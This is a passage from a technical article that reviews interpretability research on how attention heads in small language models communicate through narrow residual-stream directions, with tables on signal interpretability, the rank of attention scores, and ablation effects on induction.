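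The fall from "20 or fewer" to "mostly one" partly reflects differences in method. The 2024 figure covers all the directions behind one attention score, while the ACC++ figure covers only those in the message from one earlier part of the model. A head can receive several such messages along different directions. ACC++ also removes one direction at a time and stops once the attention is low enough, which favours low counts.

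The circuits are sparse. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit for a names prompt has 85 nodes and 154 connections, where each node is one part of the model at one token. In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit for a task of choosing the right pronoun has eight nodes and seven connections.

Counting the directions a head uses on one prompt also understates how many it uses overall. Franco and colleagues translated the names task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLPs took part in each language, but they often used different signals. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

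Related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with the syntactic distance between the languages, though across only six pairs of languages. If heads use separate directions for the Spanish and English versions of the same task, studying a single set of prompts can't reveal all of a head's channels.

### Jobs that need many directions

Duplicate token head 3.0 has to compare nearly everything in two tokens' stream vectors to check whether the tokens are the same. Comparing them along one direction isn't enough. Suppose a head reads one number from each token along that direction and scores a pair by multiplying their numbers. If two words have the numbers 1 and 3, the first scores 1 with a copy of itself but 3 with the second, so the head attends to the wrong word.

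With two directions, the head could place the tokens around a circle, where each scores highest with its own copy. But GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so neighbours on the circle would be almost impossible to tell apart. Each extra direction lets the head space the tokens further apart.

The same reasoning applies to messages, and may explain why no single component stands out in the message from previous token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. The inhibition channel carries an unusually simple message, so it is not a sound basis for generalising about all communication between heads.

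### How many signals have a recognisable meaning

A signal along one direction is easier to study than a blend of 20, but it need not mean anything that a person would recognise. Franco and colleagues tested this automatically, using signals from 100 names prompts:

1. They searched 10,000 documents from the Pile for the pairs of tokens that activated a signal most strongly.
2. They gave the 40 strongest examples to a language model, which wrote a short description of what they had in common.
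3. They mixed 20 of the strongest examples with 20 random ones, and a language model judged whether the description fitted each.
4. They counted the signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones. They set the cut-off so that about 5% of the signals that passed should be false positives.

| Model | Signals tested | Judge's median accuracy | Share interpretable |
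|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160m | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to separate such meanings, reach an accuracy of 0.76 on the same kind of test, where guessing would give 0.50.

In GPT-2 small, the judge accepts a signal's description for a median of about 17 of the 20 strong examples and about 8 of the 20 random ones. A useless description would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time. In Gemma-2 2B, the medians are about 16 and 12, and a useless description would do as well about 15% of the time.

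"Interpretable" is a fairly low standard, because a description can meet it even if it also fits many examples where the signal is weak. Franco and colleagues say the criterion is meant to separate signal from noise rather than measure how good a description is.

Some signals may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The search used chunks of 32 tokens, so a signal linking words further apart would never appear in its natural setting. The descriptions also depend on how well one language model detects the pattern.

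The fall from 63% to 31% is still a reason for caution about larger models. Single-direction signals are also the most common kind in Gemma-2 2B, but more than two thirds of all its signals have no description that passes. Because the three models come from different families, it is unclear whether size caused the fall.

### Few directions in use, many in the weights

Lee's main result is a contrast between what the QK weights could do and what they do on real text. For a passage of 256 tokens, Lee took the table of a head's attention scores between all pairs of tokens and subtracted each row's average, which doesn't affect the softmax output. The SVD of this table shows how many independent patterns it contains. These are the numbers of components that account for 90% of the variation, for the median head:

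| Model | Maximum rank of QK matrix | QK matrix | Attention scores on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The passages came from five books, including ones by Dickens and Darwin, and the counts hardly changed from book to book. Lee concludes that the simplicity comes from the text and the vectors it produces, not from the weights.

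This agrees with the idea that a head uses few directions at a time, but it measures something slightly different. The components of Lee's table are patterns over tokens, such as "every word attends more to the first word", rather than directions in the residual stream. If every key in a passage lay along one line, the table would have a single component, even if that line were an equal mixture of all 64 key directions. A tracing method based on the SVD of the QK matrix could then find 64 contributions where Lee finds one.

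The value of 2 for GPT-2 small may also largely reflect an uninteresting pattern. Heads usually attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and a very high score for that token in every row would account for much of the variation. The table, as Lee defines it, also includes each token's scores for *later* tokens, which these models never use.

More importantly, capturing 90% of the variation doesn't mean reproducing 90% of the behaviour. Lee rebuilt the attention patterns from the top components and compared them with the originals. With ten components, roughly 16% to 23% of a token's attention typically went to the wrong tokens, depending on the model. With 40 components, the figure was still 3% to 7%. Lee leaves open how these errors build up over many layers and how much they would harm the model's predictions.

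Lee also argues that the important directions change with every context, so no fixed selection of them would work for all text. The two sets of counts don't show this, because a head could have a flat QK matrix and still receive inputs that always lie in the same few directions. Ruling that out would require comparing the directions themselves across passages, and Lee reports only how many there are.

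But other results make the claim plausible. Franco and Crovella found that heads use completely different components when they attend mainly to one token than when they don't, and the mGPT circuits used different signals in different languages.

### A narrow channel need not be private

A channel can also be narrow and still matter to much of the model. Wang, whose map scores every pair of heads, used the same weights to look for directions in the stream that many heads share. The method gives each direction *v* of length one the score

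```
sum over matrices X of  ‖v · X‖² / ‖X‖²
```

The sum covers the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, as well as the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. Dividing by ‖*X*‖² weights each matrix equally.

Wang picked two of the ten highest-scoring orthogonal directions, choosing those that carry the most information about position relative to information about token identity. For GPT-2 models, one can calculate this from the weights. Pythia has no position vectors, so Wang estimated the positional information from activations on random tokens.

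Wang then removed these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction. To measure copying, Wang used test prompts containing 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that can copy predicts the repeat much better than the original, so the size of this improvement measures its induction ability. Wang also measured the loss on ordinary text from the Pile, in nats. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

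| Model | Induction ability destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the ability and raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats. (Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing random directions already destroyed most of its copying.)

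Two directions out of 4,096 are enough to stop Pythia-6.9B from copying, but loss on ordinary text also rises sharply. Even the smallest rise, 1.3 nats, makes the correct token nearly four times less likely. A model that gave all 50,000 or so tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models almost unable to predict text.

Intervening on heads was much more selective than removing the two directions. Holding the 30 heads of GPT-2 small's induction community at their average outputs destroyed 94.7% of the induction ability but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats. Removing the two directions had about the same effect on copying but raised the loss on ordinary text three times as much. The directions are narrow, but many other parts of the model rely on them.

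This is partly because Wang's method selects directions that many matrices share. The inhibition directions may not be shared as widely. One could test this by removing the output direction of 8.10.1 from the residual stream and measuring the loss on ordinary text in the same way.

Some of the damage may also come from removing the heads' average output, which later layers come to depend on. Wang held the heads at their averages because removing the average exaggerates a head's importance. Deleting the two directions removes the average along them as well as the variation. Random directions are a poor control for this if the average output along them is much smaller.

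The result shows that copying fails without these two dimensions, not that an induction signal fits into them. Also deleting a third and fourth direction made no difference to copying in two of the three Pythia models and reduced it by another 12 to 14 percentage points in Pythia-2.8B. But the signal must still specify which of tens of thousands of tokens to copy, and most of that information probably travels along other directions that depend on these two for position.

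### Monitoring and editing

Merullo and colleagues hope that weight analysis will help people steer and edit models. A narrow channel is also attractive for monitoring because a single dot product is enough to read it. In GPT-2 small, the sign of what 8.10.1 writes would indicate which of two names the model is steering away from. Such a monitor would miss anything the inhibition heads send along other directions. None of these studies built one.

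A monitor for these signals would also be hard to extend to everything a model does. Gemma-2 2B produced about 220 signals per names prompt, and roughly 150 of them have no description that passes the test. If Lee is right that the important directions change with context, a monitor with a fixed list of directions would miss signals on unfamiliar text, where it would be most needed.

The effect of an edit depends on its location. Deleting a component from one inhibition head's weights changes little because three other heads still write along the same direction. Deleting that direction from the residual stream removes what every component writes along it, but also affects every component that reads it, as in Wang's experiment.

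A small change to the residual stream doesn't guarantee a small side effect. When Franco and colleagues removed ACC++ signals, performance on the names task changed more than when they removed random signals, while the stream's cosine similarity to its original value stayed near 0.99. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover ordinary text.

Nobody has yet shown an inhibition channel in a frontier model. Merullo and colleagues found theirs in two tiny models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a related signal on the query side. It reports that the query weights of heads in later layers align with a subspace, spanned by selected singular vectors, that holds information about the correct answer. The heads use that information to find and retrieve the answer, whereas an inhibition signal marks what to avoid.
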